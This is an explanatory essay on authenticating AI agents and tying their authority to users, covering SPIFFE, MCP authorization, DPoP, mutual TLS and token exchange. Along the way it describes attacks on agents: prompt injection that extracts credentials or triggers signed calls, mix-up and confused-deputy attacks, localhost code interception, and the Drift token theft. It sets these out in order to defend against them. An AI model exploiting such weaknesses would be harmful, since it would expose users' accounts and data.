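A SPIFFE identity works at first only within the company that issued it, because outside services have no reason to trust that company's signing keys. Some services now accept these identities from their customers. According to Lombardo in *Assembly Required*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake had introduced ways for a customer's workloads to log in without an API key by July 2026.

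### Is an agent an ordinary workload?

Kasselman and colleagues base the IETF draft on the view that agents do not need a new kind of identity. They define an agent as a workload that repeatedly interacts with a language model and with tools until it reaches a stopping point. The identity belongs to the workload, not the model. The model must never have access to the credentials, because an attacker could use prompt injection to make it disclose them. Companies have been issuing identities to workloads for years. Lombardo, a co-author of the draft, argues that the standards already exist and that developers mainly lacked a guide to combining them.

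Some participants disagreed with the draft when it came before an IETF working group on workload identity in July 2026. According to the minutes, one opposed it because it "conflates definition", and another asked whether the group could separate agents from workloads. A third did not believe that all agents are workloads, and asked whether something with only a client ID and a secret would count as one. A company that rents an agent from a vendor may have only the ID and secret to go by, because it can't inspect the process. More of the recorded speakers favoured the draft than opposed it, and by September the working group had adopted Kasselman and colleagues' text as the basis for its own.

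Unmitigated Risk raises the other main objection, which is that agents, unlike traditional workloads, find unexpected uses for whatever access they have. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that identity infrastructure for agents must be designed from first principles. Yet of the ten standards and guidance documents they rated, they judged only workload identity, including SPIFFE, ready for production.

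Agents are unpredictable, which is a good reason to be careful about their permissions but has little bearing on how to issue their certificates. SPIRE can identify a program just as reliably when its behavior is erratic. Lombardo himself lists ways in which agents are riskier than other workloads, such as regularly crossing from one company's systems into another's. Comparing agents with other workloads becomes misleading when someone treats the identity as evidence of future conduct. If a payroll program runs from approved code, its owner has a fairly good idea of what it will do. The same check on an agent's code is much less informative, because the agent's behavior depends so much on the model and on what it reads.

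### Registering with an authorization server

The airline doesn't run the platform behind Ana's assistant, so it needs another way to identify the program that asks for access to her booking. OAuth uses a client ID for this. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) gives three ways to obtain one.

The oldest method is advance registration. A developer at Ana's company registers the assistant with the airline, which issues a client ID and perhaps a secret. The airline can ask for a contract or phone the company first, so the ID may provide a lot of assurance. Under MCP, clients should use such an ID if they have one. But a user can point an MCP client at any server, and no developer can register in advance with every authorization server.

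Dynamic client registration, the source of the most common flaws that Zhou and colleagues found, lets an assistant register without paperwork. The assistant contacts an open web address, gives its name and a return address for the code it will exchange for a token, and immediately receives an ID. Nobody checks the name, so a malicious program can call itself Ana's assistant. The ID shows little more than that the same client has registered before. Each registration also adds a record to the authorization server's database, so an attacker can flood the database by registering repeatedly. MCP deprecated dynamic registration in July 2026, though clients may still use it with older servers.

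MCP now recommends Client ID Metadata Documents, in which the client ID is a web address. The assistant's developer publishes a short document at that address containing the ID, the assistant's name and its permitted return addresses. When the assistant asks for access, the airline's authorization server fetches the document and checks that the ID inside matches the address exactly and that the requested return address is on the list. The server then shows Ana the assistant's name and asks for her approval. If she agrees, it sends the code to the return address.

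The evidence of the assistant's identity here is control of a web domain, and no registrar vouches for it. This is good evidence if the airline knows the domain. But a fraudster can buy a similar-looking domain and publish a valid document there, so MCP allows authorization servers to accept only domains they trust.

The ID is also public, so anyone can copy it into a request. The sample document in the MCP specification uses no client authentication. The main protection is then that the server sends the code only to a return address on the developer's list. A developer who wants stronger proof can publish a public key in the document and have the assistant sign its token requests with the matching private key. *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026) forbids shared secrets with these documents, since anyone can read them.

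A metadata document normally identifies the product. If forty companies use the same assistant and its vendor publishes one document, the airline sees the same client ID for all of them. Ana's company could publish its own document to identify its deployment, but the airline still wouldn't know which copy or session was calling.

### Decentralised identifiers and agent cards

Advance registration requires a relationship with each service, and SPIFFE requires a common platform or an agreement between companies. Decentralised identifiers, which the World Wide Web Consortium standardised in 2022, require none of these. The owner generates a key pair and creates an identifier without asking a central registrar. Others use the identifier to find a document containing the public key. The document may be on a website, on a blockchain or encoded in the identifier itself.

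The identifier alone shows only that today's caller holds the same key as yesterday's. It doesn't show who owns the agent, and an owner whose agent has been banned can usually make a new identifier easily. Verifiable credentials can show who the owner is. For example, Ana's company could sign a statement that a certain identifier belongs to its travel assistant until 31 March. The assistant would present the statement to the airline, which would check the company's signature and make the assistant prove that it holds the identifier's key.

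The airline then has to decide whether to trust the company that signed the statement, and it needs a way to learn if the company withdraws it. This may be worth the trouble for an agent that deals with many businesses, because different organisations can vouch for different things. Ana's employer could confirm that it owns the assistant, and a testing firm could confirm that it has assessed the software. Within one company, SPIFFE gives much the same assurance with fewer parts. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list decentralised identifiers, managed identity services and public key infrastructure as options, without preferring any.

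Agents that communicate through A2A also publish an agent card, a document that lists the agent's name, provider and web address, the tasks it offers and the kinds of login it accepts. Ana's assistant would read the hotel agent's card before sending that agent a request. The hotel agent's operator writes the card, so an unsigned card is only the operator's own description of the agent.

A2A lets the operator sign the card. Ana's assistant can then check that nobody has changed the card since the holder of a particular key signed it. This is useful if the assistant found the card in a public directory, where someone could have replaced the hotel agent's address with their own. It adds much less if the card and the key both come from the hotel agent's website, since an attacker who takes over the site can replace both. A signature also doesn't show that the contents are true, since an operator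 can sign a card for a booking service that doesn't exist. The card doesn't identify whoever presents it either, because it is public and anyone can copy it. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that signing protects only the card's integrity, and that A2A leaves decisions about identity to other protocols.

### A registry, and the agents that agents create

A company using any of these methods can still lose track of which agents it has. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a trusted registry that links each agent's identity to an approved role. Each agent should have its own keys or certificates, and the company's systems should refuse any agent or key not in the registry.

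At Ana's company, the entry for the travel assistant might contain its identifier, its public key, its role and the name of the employee responsible for it. When the assistant contacts the expenses server, the server checks the assistant's certificate and then looks for its entry. The server would reject a developer's forgotten test agent, even one with a genuine certificate, because it has no entry.

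The agencies also tell companies to compare the registry periodically with the agents that are running. This can reveal agents that nobody registered, and entries for agents that stopped running months ago, whose keys an attacker could still use.

Sub-agents make this harder. The assistant may create a fare-comparison agent that exists for twenty seconds, and the agencies warn that operators can't always see when this happens. If an administrator has to enter every agent in the registry by hand, the company's systems will refuse the sub-agent. The easy workaround is to let the sub-agent use its parent's credential. At the IETF meeting in July, Karthik Rampalli said that every request from a sub-agent then looks as if it came from the parent, and that one compromised parent can affect the whole chain.

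One participant asked how agents could share a credential that requires proof of possession, since the sub-agent should not have the parent's private key. The answer depends partly on how the developer builds the sub-agent. If it runs as a separate process, SPIRE can give it its own identity. But many sub-agents are only another loop inside the parent's program, with access to the same memory and keys. SPIRE identifies processes, so it can't tell the parent from the sub-agent. The program would have to label the sub-agent's requests, and the receiver would have to trust the label.

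A registry could handle short-lived agents if the platform that starts them also registers them. The platform would create an entry with a new key, the parent's identifier and an expiry time, and delete the entry when the task ends. This would fit the agencies' advice that agents should delegate work only with an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom. An administrator could approve the fare-comparison role once, without approving each of the thousand agents that perform it.

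Carleton takes a different approach for services outside the company. People who create agents on a hosted platform usually aren't authorized to issue credentials at the services those agents will use. Carleton argues that if every agent had to be registered separately at a service, customers would keep sharing one credential among all their agents. Under this draft, an administrator tells the service once to trust the part of the platform that signs for Ana's company. The service must then accept any agent that part of the platform vouches for, even one that is new to it, but what the agent may do is decided separately.

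This appears to contradict the agencies' rule that systems should refuse any unlisted agent, but a company could combine the two approaches. It would keep the full registry and have the platform sign only for registered agents, while the airline would list only the issuer. The airline would then rely on the company to keep its registry accurate, and would have no direct way to learn that an agent had been permanently retired. Carleton notes that no signal for this exists yet, so an old agent's access ends only when its last proof and token expire.

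### What attestation leaves out

Attestation is signed evidence about what software is running and where. In the SPIRE example, it covers the machine, the system account and the container image. Some processors can also sign a measurement of the code loaded into a protected area of memory, which makes it hard for even the machine's administrator to substitute another program.

Workload identity usually omits much of what determines an agent's behaviour. The model often runs at another company, and its provider can update it without changing anything on the customer's servers. The system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, may be stored in a database outside the container image. The agent's memory changes as people use it. Otsuka and colleagues describe workload identity as authenticating "the container and not the content".

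Ana's assistant could therefore change considerably in a week while keeping the same identity. On Tuesday the provider replaces the model with a newer version that reads dates differently. On Wednesday someone in the travel department edits the prompt so that the assistant prioritizes the cheapest fare in any three-day window. On Thursday the assistant saves a misleading sentence from a supplier's email to its memory. SPIRE correctly renews the same identifier each time, because the approved program is still running on the approved machine.

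The company could add some of this to the evidence. Unmitigated Risk proposes a statement naming the model, the user, the session and the permitted actions. The agent's software would compute a hash of the statement, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text, and the processor would include the hash in the evidence it signs. The receiver could then be confident that the statement came from the attested environment and that nobody had edited it since. But the processor cannot check which model answered. If the software wrongly names last month's model, the processor will still sign the hash. A signature from the model's provider, which the post also mentions, would be better evidence of which model answered.

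System prompts are easier to check because the company can compute a hash of the approved prompt and refuse to renew the agent's credential if the prompt in use doesn't match. Kasselman and colleagues include configuration among the things an issuer may check, though they don't require any particular check. Memory is harder to check because it is supposed to change, so there is no approved version to compare it with. A company can save copies for an investigator to read later, or clear the memory between tasks, which makes the memory less useful.

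It is also unclear how much an agent must change before it should get a new identity. If every edit to the prompt created one, the assistant's history would be split across dozens of identities and other services would have to approve it repeatedly. If no change did, an approval from January would still cover an agent with a different model, prompt and set of tools. Metadata documents have a similar problem. According to Parecki and Smith, an operator may intentionally update the document without changing its address, while a client that moves its document to a new address appears to be a different client. A sensible compromise would be to keep the identifier, record the model and prompt versions with each credential, and ask for new approval when either changes substantially.

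### Agents on a user's own laptop

This is harder when the agent runs on Ana's laptop. SPIRE can verify the identity of a process on a server because the company controls the machine and an intruder would have to break in. Ana can install what she likes on her personal laptop, and a malicious program running under her account may be able to read the agent's files and copy its keys.

A secret inside the application doesn't help, because every customer downloads the same application and anyone can extract the secret and put it in an imitation. Metadata documents don't solve the problem either. A desktop program typically receives its approval code at "localhost", which means the user's own machine. The vendor's document lists that address, and any other program on the machine may be able to listen there. If an attacker persuades Ana to run an imitation, it can therefore use the genuine client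 ID, wait for her to approve what looks like a familiar product, and collect the code.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* says that metadata documents alone can't prevent this. Authorization servers must show the user the host name in the return address, and should add a warning when a client lists only localhost addresses. But the genuine program triggers the same warning, so Ana has little reason to refuse.

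The August 2025 MCP post proposes signed software statements as a stronger defence. Ana would first log in to the vendor's service through the application. The service would sign a short-lived statement of the application's identity, and the application would pass it to the airline's authorization server, which would verify the signature with the vendor's public key. To get a statement, an imitation application would have to break into the vendor's service or get through its login while posing as the real one. This is a considerable improvement, but the vendor still has to recognise its own software on a machine it doesn't control.

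An operating system such as Windows or macOS could attest that the program requesting access is the one its developer signed. The MCP post describes this as the strongest protection but leaves it as future work. A laptop's security chip can already keep a private key from being copied, but it can't always stop a malicious program on the same laptop from using the key through the chip.

Ana's employer has more options if it owns the laptop. Device-management software can report whether the machine has its updates and whether someone has switched off its protections, and the employer can issue the agent's credential only if the report is satisfactory. The employer could also run the agent on a company server and use the laptop only as a screen. The server could then confirm the process's identity in the usual way, but the agent would lose direct access to the files on the laptop, including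 the old ticket Ana saved there.

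## How does a tool check which agent is calling?

An agent's identity helps the airline only if the airline's tool server can check it when a call arrives. For remote servers that require a login, the July 2026 version of MCP specifies how an assistant gets a token and how the server verifies it. The procedure is long because an attacker could misdirect or steal the login at almost any step.

### Finding the right login service

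Suppose Ana's assistant has never contacted the airline's tool server. It sends its request without a token, and the server refuses it with the status code 401, which means "unauthorized". The refusal normally includes the address of a short document listing the authorization servers the tool server accepts. If the address is missing, the assistant looks for the document at a standard location on the same site. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) explains that because the assistant never has to guess where to log in, it is harder to trick into using the wrong login service.

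The assistant then fetches a second document, in which the authorization server gives its identifier, called the issuer, and the addresses for logging in and collecting tokens. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026), the issuer must be identical to the identifier that the assistant used to find the document. Otherwise an attacker could publish a document on their own site that claimed to come from the airline's login service. The assistant records the issuer for a later check.

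Following these addresses is risky because a malicious tool server can list any address in its documents. On the large cloud platforms, for example, a program can request credentials from an address that works only from inside the platform. If the assistant runs there and a malicious server lists that address, the assistant may fetch the company's cloud credentials and reveal them in an error message. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* therefore advises clients to block requests to private addresses and to apply the same rule to redirects.

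### Login, and a token for one server

The assistant also needs a client ID, which it usually gets from a metadata document or advance registration. Before it opens the airline's login page in Ana's browser, it generates a long random value called the verifier and computes a hash of it, called the challenge. It sends only the challenge with the login request. Ana logs in and approves access, and the authorization server sends her browser back to the assistant with a one-time code. The assistant then sends the code and the verifier to the authorization server, which hashes the verifier and issues a token only if the result equals the challenge.

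This technique, called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), protects against interception of the code. A program that sees the code and the challenge still can't recover the verifier from the hash. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires clients to use PKCE and to stop if the authorization server's document doesn't list support for it.

PKCE shows only that the program collecting the token is the one that started the login. It doesn't help against an imitation of the assistant on Ana's laptop, because the imitation starts the login itself and has its own verifier.

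Both the login request and the token request must also include a resource parameter, which names the tool server that will receive the token. The authorization server records that name in the token as its audience. Suppose a dishonest outside company runs a seat-map tool server that accepts tokens from the airline's authorization server. It receives a token from the assistant whenever Ana looks for a window seat. If the token had no audience, the company could present it to the booking server and cancel her flight. If the token lists the seat-map server as its audience, the booking server can refuse it.

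The protection works only if the authorization server records the audience and the booking server checks it. MCP has required the resource parameter since June 2025, but WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, reports that many implementations still omit the parameter or the server's check.

### Mix-ups between authorization servers

Ana's assistant may log in to a dozen services through a dozen authorization servers. Suppose an attacker runs one of them, for a restaurant-booking tool she adds. When the assistant opens that server's login page, the server redirects her browser to the airline's real one. Ana sees a familiar site and her assistant's name, so she approves. The airline sends a code back to the assistant. The assistant has recorded this as a restaurant login, so it sends the code to the attacker's server.

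Security engineers call this a mix-up attack. PKCE doesn't stop it, because the assistant sends the attacker the verifier along with the code. The attacker can exchange the two for a token that works on Ana's airline account.

The July 2026 version of MCP counters the attack with an issuer check. An authorization server should include its issuer in the response that contains the code, and the assistant must compare it with the issuer it recorded at the start. Here the response contains the airline's issuer, but the assistant recorded the restaurant's, so it discards the code without sending it to anyone. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* lists a related rule. A client must store its login credentials separately for each authorization server and may not reuse them with another, so the restaurant can't collect a secret that the airline issued.

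Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, points out that none of these checks is new to OAuth, but they matter more in MCP because one client may deal with many servers in different organisations. Model Context Protocol (2026) gives the same reason for adding the issuer check.

The check still has a gap, because authorization servers don't have to include the issuer in their responses. If the issuer is missing, the assistant rejects the response only when the document it fetched at the start indicated that the server would include one. In a mix-up, that document comes from the attacker, who will leave this indication out. Ana is therefore safe only if the airline's own server includes its issuer. A future version of Model Context Protocol is expected to make this compulsory.

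### Checking the token, and not passing it on

The assistant now repeats its original request with the token in a header, and must include the token in every later request. It must not put the token in the web address, which many systems log. The tool server checks that the token is valid, has not expired and names this server as its audience. If a check fails, the server returns another 401. If the token is valid but its scope is too narrow, the server should return a 403 ("forbidden") and name the scope the call requires.

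To change the booking, the airline's tool server has to contact the reservation system. It must obtain a separate token for the reservation system, because MCP forbids forwarding the assistant's token, a shortcut called token passthrough. If the reservation system accepted the assistant's token, the assistant, or a thief with a copy of the token, could skip the tool server and its rate limits and call the reservation system directly. The reservation system's log could also show the assistant as the sender of a request that came from the tool server.

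A tool server with its own token can still become a confused deputy. For example, a server might connect many assistants to one calendar service using a single client ID. When Ana approves the connection, the calendar service stores a cookie in her browser so it won't have to ask again. An attacker then registers a client with the tool server and sends Ana a link that starts a new login. If she clicks it, the calendar service finds the cookie and skips the approval page, and the tool server sends a code to the attacker's return address. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can read Ana's calendar. The Model Context Protocol requires such servers to get Ana's approval for each client before contacting the calendar service.

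Servers must also avoid treating other values as credentials. Earlier versions of MCP gave each connection a session ID, which the July 2026 version removed. A server that needs to store something between requests, such as a half-finished rebooking, now gives the assistant an identifier called a handle, which the assistant sends back with the next call. If the server accepted the handle as proof of identity, anyone who guessed it could finish the rebooking as they chose. The server should store the handle with the user identified by the verified token, and refuse it from any other user.

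After all these checks, the airline knows that its authorization server issued the token for this tool server, and that Ana approved a particular client. It still doesn't know which copy of the assistant is calling.

### Why local servers skip the login

The procedure depends on web addresses, status codes and headers, which a typical local server doesn't have. The local server exchanges text with the assistant through standard input and output, a channel that other programs can't connect to, so it has no unknown callers to identify.

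A local server therefore uses the credentials it takes from its environment to access other services. A key for Ana's online documents, for example, identifies Ana or her company to the document service, but it doesn't identify the assistant to the local server.

A local server is less safe if the developer makes it listen on a network port, even one that accepts connections only from the same machine, because other programs on the laptop can then call it. A website can sometimes reach it too, through DNS rebinding, in which the attacker makes a web address point to the visitor's own machine after the page has loaded. Model Context Protocol's security guidance recommends the private channel, or else a token or a restricted connection.

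### Stolen tokens and the Drift case

For remote servers, the checks described so far verify the token but not the program that sends it. A stolen bearer token passes all of them if it has the right issuer and audience and has not expired. Encryption protects the token in transit, but thieves usually take tokens from logs, caches or client storage at either end of the connection.

The largest theft of this sort from an AI product came in August 2025. Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent, talks to visitors on companies' websites. Many customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep client records, and Drift held OAuth tokens for those connections. A group that Google tracks as UNC6395 obtained the tokens. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the group used them from 8 August or earlier until at least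 18 August. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August, so the thieves had usable credentials for about twelve days.

The thieves counted the records in a customer's account, then exported them in bulk. In one query, they requested up to 10,000 support cases at a time. They searched the results for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for the data service Snowflake, which could give them access to further systems. Google later found that they had also used tokens from Drift's email product on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, so the number that actually lost data could be lower.

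The thieves used genuine tokens at the service that had accepted them all along, so an audience check would have passed. They didn't need to exploit a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. The requests contained clues. Some came through Tor, a network that hides the sender's location, and one of the thieves' programs used the name "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0". A more careful thief could have copied the name that Drift's own software used.

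The revocation on 20 August covered refresh tokens as well as access tokens. A client sends an access token with each request, and uses a refresh token to get a new access token when the old one expires, without asking the user again. A company that limits its access tokens to ten minutes therefore gains little if a thief can steal the refresh token too. MCP requires authorization servers to replace the refresh token at each use for clients that have no credential of their own, such as most desktop programs. The server can then detect when a thief and the real client both try to use the same refresh token.

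### DPoP, a signature with every request

A stolen token would be useless if using it also required a secret that never left the assistant. The standard way to require this over the web is Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which Fett, Campbell and colleagues define in *RFC 9449* as follows:

1. The assistant generates a key pair and keeps the private key to itself.
2. When it exchanges the login code for a token, it attaches a proof, which is a short signed statement containing the public key.
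3. The authorization server checks the signature and ties the token to that public key, for example by putting a hash of the key inside the token.
4. Each time the assistant calls the tool server, it sends the token and a newly signed proof.
5. The tool server checks the signature and confirms that the key in the proof matches the one tied to the token. If they don't match, it refuses the call.

A thief might copy a proof along with the token, so each proof contains several details that limit its reuse.

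| Contents of the proof | Misuse this prevents |
|---|---|
| The method and web address of the request | Sending the proof to a different server |
| The time of creation | Using it long afterwards |
| A unique identifier | Using it twice |
| A hash of the token | Combining it with another token |
| A recent random value from the server, if the server requires one | Preparing proofs in advance |

Fett and colleagues illustrate the last row with a bank employee who signs a batch of proofs on an office computer, dates them in the future, and takes them home. The bank's server would accept them from the home computer, even though that computer has never held the key. If every proof must include an unpredictable value that the server issued recently, the employee can't prepare them in advance.

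DPoP lets a tool server check that the caller holds the same key as the program that collected the token. It doesn't authenticate the client or show who wrote that program, so an imitation assistant can generate its own key pair, persuade Ana to log in, and receive a token tied to that key.

The proof also covers little of an MCP request. On a conventional web service, reading a timetable and cancelling a booking usually have different addresses, so a proof for one won't work for the other. An MCP server can receive every tool call by the same method at a single address, with the name of the tool in a header and the details of the call in the body. DPoP signs neither the headers nor the body. Someone who controlled a gateway between the assistant and the server could replace a timetable request with a cancellation, and the proof would still be valid. Fett and colleagues deliberately left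 out the body to keep DPoP simple, and rely on TLS to protect it. This is reasonable when TLS runs all the way from the assistant to the server, but many companies decrypt traffic at a gateway first.

MCP's core rules don't yet provide for DPoP. Under these rules, clients send tokens with the label "Bearer", and a server that supports only this label would probably accept a DPoP token without checking for a proof. A thief could then use a stolen DPoP token like any other bearer token. A server that supports both types must reject a DPoP token that arrives without its proof.

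According to WorkOS, the social network Bluesky requires DPoP for every authorized request, and FAPI 2.0, a security standard for open banking, accepts it as one of two ways to tie a token to its holder. *EPOP* (2026), an internet draft from July, proposes a related method that would cover MCP and several protocols that don't run over the web.

### Certificate-bound tokens

*RFC 8705*, by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, describes another way to tie a token to a key, using mutual TLS. The assistant presents a certificate when it connects to the authorization server and signs some of the setup messages with its private key. The authorization server puts a hash of the certificate in the token. When the assistant later connects to the tool server, it has to use the same certificate and prove again that it holds the key. The tool server compares the certificate's hash with the one in the token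 and returns a 401 if they differ.

The assistant proves possession of its private key once per connection instead of signing each request. TLS then protects everything sent over the connection, including the body, so an outsider can't move a captured request to another connection. This suits a company that runs both the assistant and the expenses server and can issue certificates to each. It works less well for programs in a browser, where the DPoP standard describes choosing a certificate as a poor experience for users.

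The server also has to decide whether to require a certificate while setting up the connection, before it receives the token. A server with both kinds of caller might therefore need two addresses. Renewing certificates can also cause trouble, since the token contains a hash of one particular certificate. If SPIRE replaces the assistant's certificate every hour, a token tied to the old certificate will fail on connections that use the new one, and the assistant will have to get a new token.

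The certificate doesn't always identify anyone. Campbell and colleagues let a client without its own login credential create and sign the certificate itself. A thief who lacks the key then can't use the token, but the airline learns nothing about the assistant's owner from the certificate.

### How much time a leak gives an attacker

Suppose a debugging feature in Ana's assistant writes its credential to a log at 14:00, just after the credential was issued, and an attacker can read the log. The table compares what the attacker can do if nobody notices the leak.

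| Credential in the log | Attacker reads the log at 14:04 | Attacker reads it at 09:00 the next day |
|---|---|---|
| 90-day API key | Almost 90 days of access | About 89 days |
| 10-minute bearer token | 6 minutes | None |
| 10-minute key-bound token, without the private key | None | None |
| 10-minute key-bound token, with the private key | 6 minutes, or longer if the attacker can get new tokens | None with this token, but possibly new ones |

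The API key is valid for 12,960 times as long as either token. If a leak goes unnoticed for a week, using a ten-minute bearer token instead of the key gives most of the benefit without any new cryptography.

A program can still steal a lot of data in six minutes. At one request per second, an attacker could send 360 requests, and the thieves in the Drift case asked for 10,000 records in a single request. Short token lifetimes work better against people who find old logs than against an attacker who collects tokens automatically as they appear. Binding the token to a key helps against both, provided the key doesn't end up in the same log.

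If the key leaks, the attacker can sign valid proofs, and the token is no safer than an ordinary bearer token. If the refresh token has also leaked, the attacker can collect new tokens until someone revokes the access. The attacker can do this without a refresh token when the assistant works on its own behalf and logs in with that key. The company then has to withdraw the key itself, because the attacker could use it to replace a cancelled token.

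Keeping the key in a security chip doesn't fully prevent its misuse. Fett and colleagues note that an attacker who takes over the client can produce new proofs while the client is online and use them from another machine. An attacker using prompt injection doesn't even need to take over the client, because the assistant's software attaches a proof to any call the model requests.

It's hard to say whether key-bound tokens would have stopped the Drift thefts, because Larsen and colleagues did not explain how the thieves got the tokens. The tokens would have been useless if the thieves copied them from a database while the private keys were in a protected chip. But binding would have made little difference if the thieves found the keys next to the tokens or controlled Drift's running software. A service that holds tokens for hundreds of customers would have to keep its signing keys separate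 from the tokens to get much protection from binding.

### Signing the request itself

The NSA also recommends signing the MCP messages themselves. MCP depends on TLS to keep messages intact and has no built-in way to detect changes made after a gateway decrypts them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that attackers could alter, replay or forge messages between the parts of an agent system.

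In Ana's case, the assistant could sign a statement containing the tool's name, her booking reference, the new date, the identity of the airline's server, a random number and an expiry time thirty seconds away. The server would verify the signature with the assistant's public key, then check that the message hadn't expired and that the number wasn't in its list of recently received numbers. If a gateway changed Friday to Sunday, the signature check would fail. If someone resent the message within thirty seconds, the server would find the number in its list and reject the message. After that, it would reject the message as expired. The server needs to remember each number only until its message expires, so the list stays short.

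The assistant and the tool have to agree on exactly what the assistant signed. Software that passes a request along may reorder its fields or change its spacing without changing its meaning, and a signature over the original text would then fail verification. Developers can avoid this by defining one standard form for the text or by sending the original bytes along with the signature. The NSA describes signing as an extension that developers can add with existing libraries, so an airline and an assistant would both need to support the same format.

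Replay protection also doesn't stop duplicates caused by legitimate retries. Suppose the airline changes the booking and charges Ana's card, but the connection breaks before the reply arrives. Under the July 2026 version of MCP, the assistant has to send the call again as a new request with a new ID. It would sign this request correctly, with a new random number, so the airline could charge her twice. The NSA observed that MCP leaves this problem to developers. The usual solution is to give the operation an identifier that stays the same in every retry, so that the server can return the earlier result without repeating the work.

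### Does mutual TLS prevent a later denial?

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell developers to use mutual TLS for all calls between agents and from agents to services "to ensure non-repudiation". Non-repudiation means a party can't convincingly deny an action. Mutual TLS is a good way to authenticate these calls, but it doesn't provide non-repudiation for each one.

The assistant uses its private key only while it sets up the connection because, as Campbell and colleagues explain, the signature is part of the setup and requests come only after it. TLS protects those requests with secret keys that both sides share, so it has the same weakness as a message authentication code. The airline can be confident that a request came from the assistant, but the airline could have produced the same protected message itself, so a recording of the connection can't settle a dispute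 over who asked for Sunday.

The airline's log doesn't settle it either, because the airline writes the log. If the airline also kept the signed setup messages, it could show that someone with the assistant's key had opened a connection at about 14:00, but not what they requested. A DPoP proof is slightly more informative because it includes the method, address and time of one request, but for an MCP call it leaves out the tool and the flight date.

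A signed message would contain those details. The airline could keep it and show it to others, who could verify it with the assistant's public key. Neither the airline nor a gateway could have created the message without the private key. The airline would also need to keep the certificate, because an investigator may arrive months after an hourly certificate has expired. The assistant would also benefit from a record, such as a signed receipt from the airline confirming that it had accepted the change to Friday.

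Ana's company could still dispute this evidence by arguing that a thief had used the key, or that the assistant had misread her request. The signature shows which key was used to sign the message, but a contract or a court would determine the company's liability for that key. When a company's own agents call each other, it may not need proof that would convince an outsider. Mutual TLS and logs that the agents can't edit would usually be enough to establish which agent did what.

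### Agents on public websites

Much of what agents do on the web doesn't involve a tool server. If a small hotel doesn't have one, Ana's assistant may open the hotel's website like any other visitor. The hotel might want to allow booking assistants but block programs that copy its prices, and the two can look alike. Websites have traditionally identified programs by self-reported names and network addresses, which are no more reliable here than for tool calls.

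HTTP Message Signatures, which the IETF published as RFC 9421 in February 2024, apply the signing technique to ordinary web requests. The sender chooses parts of the request, such as the method, the site's name and certain headers, and signs them together with a creation time. It can add an expiry time and a random number to limit replay. To cover the body, the sender puts a hash of it in a header and signs that header. The signature and a list of the parts it covers go into two other headers, which sites that don't support them can ignore.

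Web Bot Auth is a proposal for using these signatures to identify automated visitors. The agent's operator publishes its public keys at a standard address on its website. Each request from the agent includes a signature and a reference to that address, and the visited site fetches the keys and checks the signature. In 2025, the internet company Cloudflare promoted the method, OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests, and the IETF formed a working group on it. At the end of that year, Web Bot Auth was still a draft, although the signature standard it uses was finished.

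How well a signature protects a request depends on what the operator signs. If the signature covers only the site's name and an expiry time, someone who captures it can attach it to a request for a different page on the same site until it expires. The site can prevent this by requiring the signature to cover the full address and a random number, and accepting each number only once.

A valid signature identifies the agent's operator by its domain. The hotel learns that the agent belongs to, say, OpenAI, but not that Ana sent it or agreed to pay for a room. As with metadata documents, the hotel also has to decide which domains to trust.

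## How can an agent's authority be tied to the user it acts for?

A hotel needs to know more than which company runs an agent before it accepts the agent's booking. According to *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025), a service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has permitted the action.

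### Acting as Ana, or acting for her

If Ana gives the assistant her company password, the expenses server treats the assistant's requests as hers. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), an internet standard, calls this impersonation, meaning that the assistant is indistinguishable from Ana within the rights it has received. Under delegation, the assistant keeps its own identity and is identified to the server as Ana's representative.

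An agent whose token names only its user, Ana, impersonates her just as it would with her password, even if the token expires after a minute and permits a single action. The short life limits the damage, but the agent's action is still logged as Ana's.

Impersonation also hides what an agent can't do. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent using the doctor's credentials to log in to a patient portal. The portal gives it everything a doctor could use, including a specialist's assessment on video. The agent can read only text, so it makes a recommendation without the video, and the doctor overlooks the standard caveat at the end. If the agent had identified itself as text-only, the portal could have prompted a human to watch the recording.

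Their framework, from January 2025, uses three tokens. The user's login provider issues an ordinary ID token, which identifies her. An agent-ID token identifies the agent and may describe its abilities and limits. The user then signs a delegation token, which sets out what the agent may do and refers to the other two tokens, for example by including a hash of each. The hashes prevent anyone from attaching Ana's permission to a different agent. But Ana would need her own signing key and software to manage it. In most OAuth systems, the authorization server signs instead, relying on her login.

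### Exchanging one token for another

OAuth's token exchange lets a program trade a token it already has for one that suits the next service. When Ana's assistant needs to record the change fee, the exchange could work like this:

1. Ana logs in to the assistant through her company's login service, and the assistant receives a token that identifies her.
2. The assistant sends this "subject token" to the company's authorization server, along with an "actor token" that identifies the assistant. It names the expenses server as the place where it will use the result.
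3. The authorization server checks both tokens and decides whether this assistant may act for Ana. Her token can include a field called "may_act" that names a permitted actor.
4. The authorization server issues a new token for the expenses server.

The contents of the new token might be:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "aud": "https://expenses.company.example",
  "sub": "ana@company.example",
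  "act": { "sub": "travel-assistant" },
  "scope": "claims:submit",
  "exp": 1796220600
}
```

The "iss" and "aud" fields hold the token's issuer and audience. The "sub" field identifies the subject, the person whose authority the token carries, and "act" identifies the actor, the party using that authority. "scope" limits the assistant to submitting claims, and "exp" is the expiry time, counted in seconds from the start of 1970. The issuer signs all these fields, so the assistant can't replace Ana's name with her manager's.

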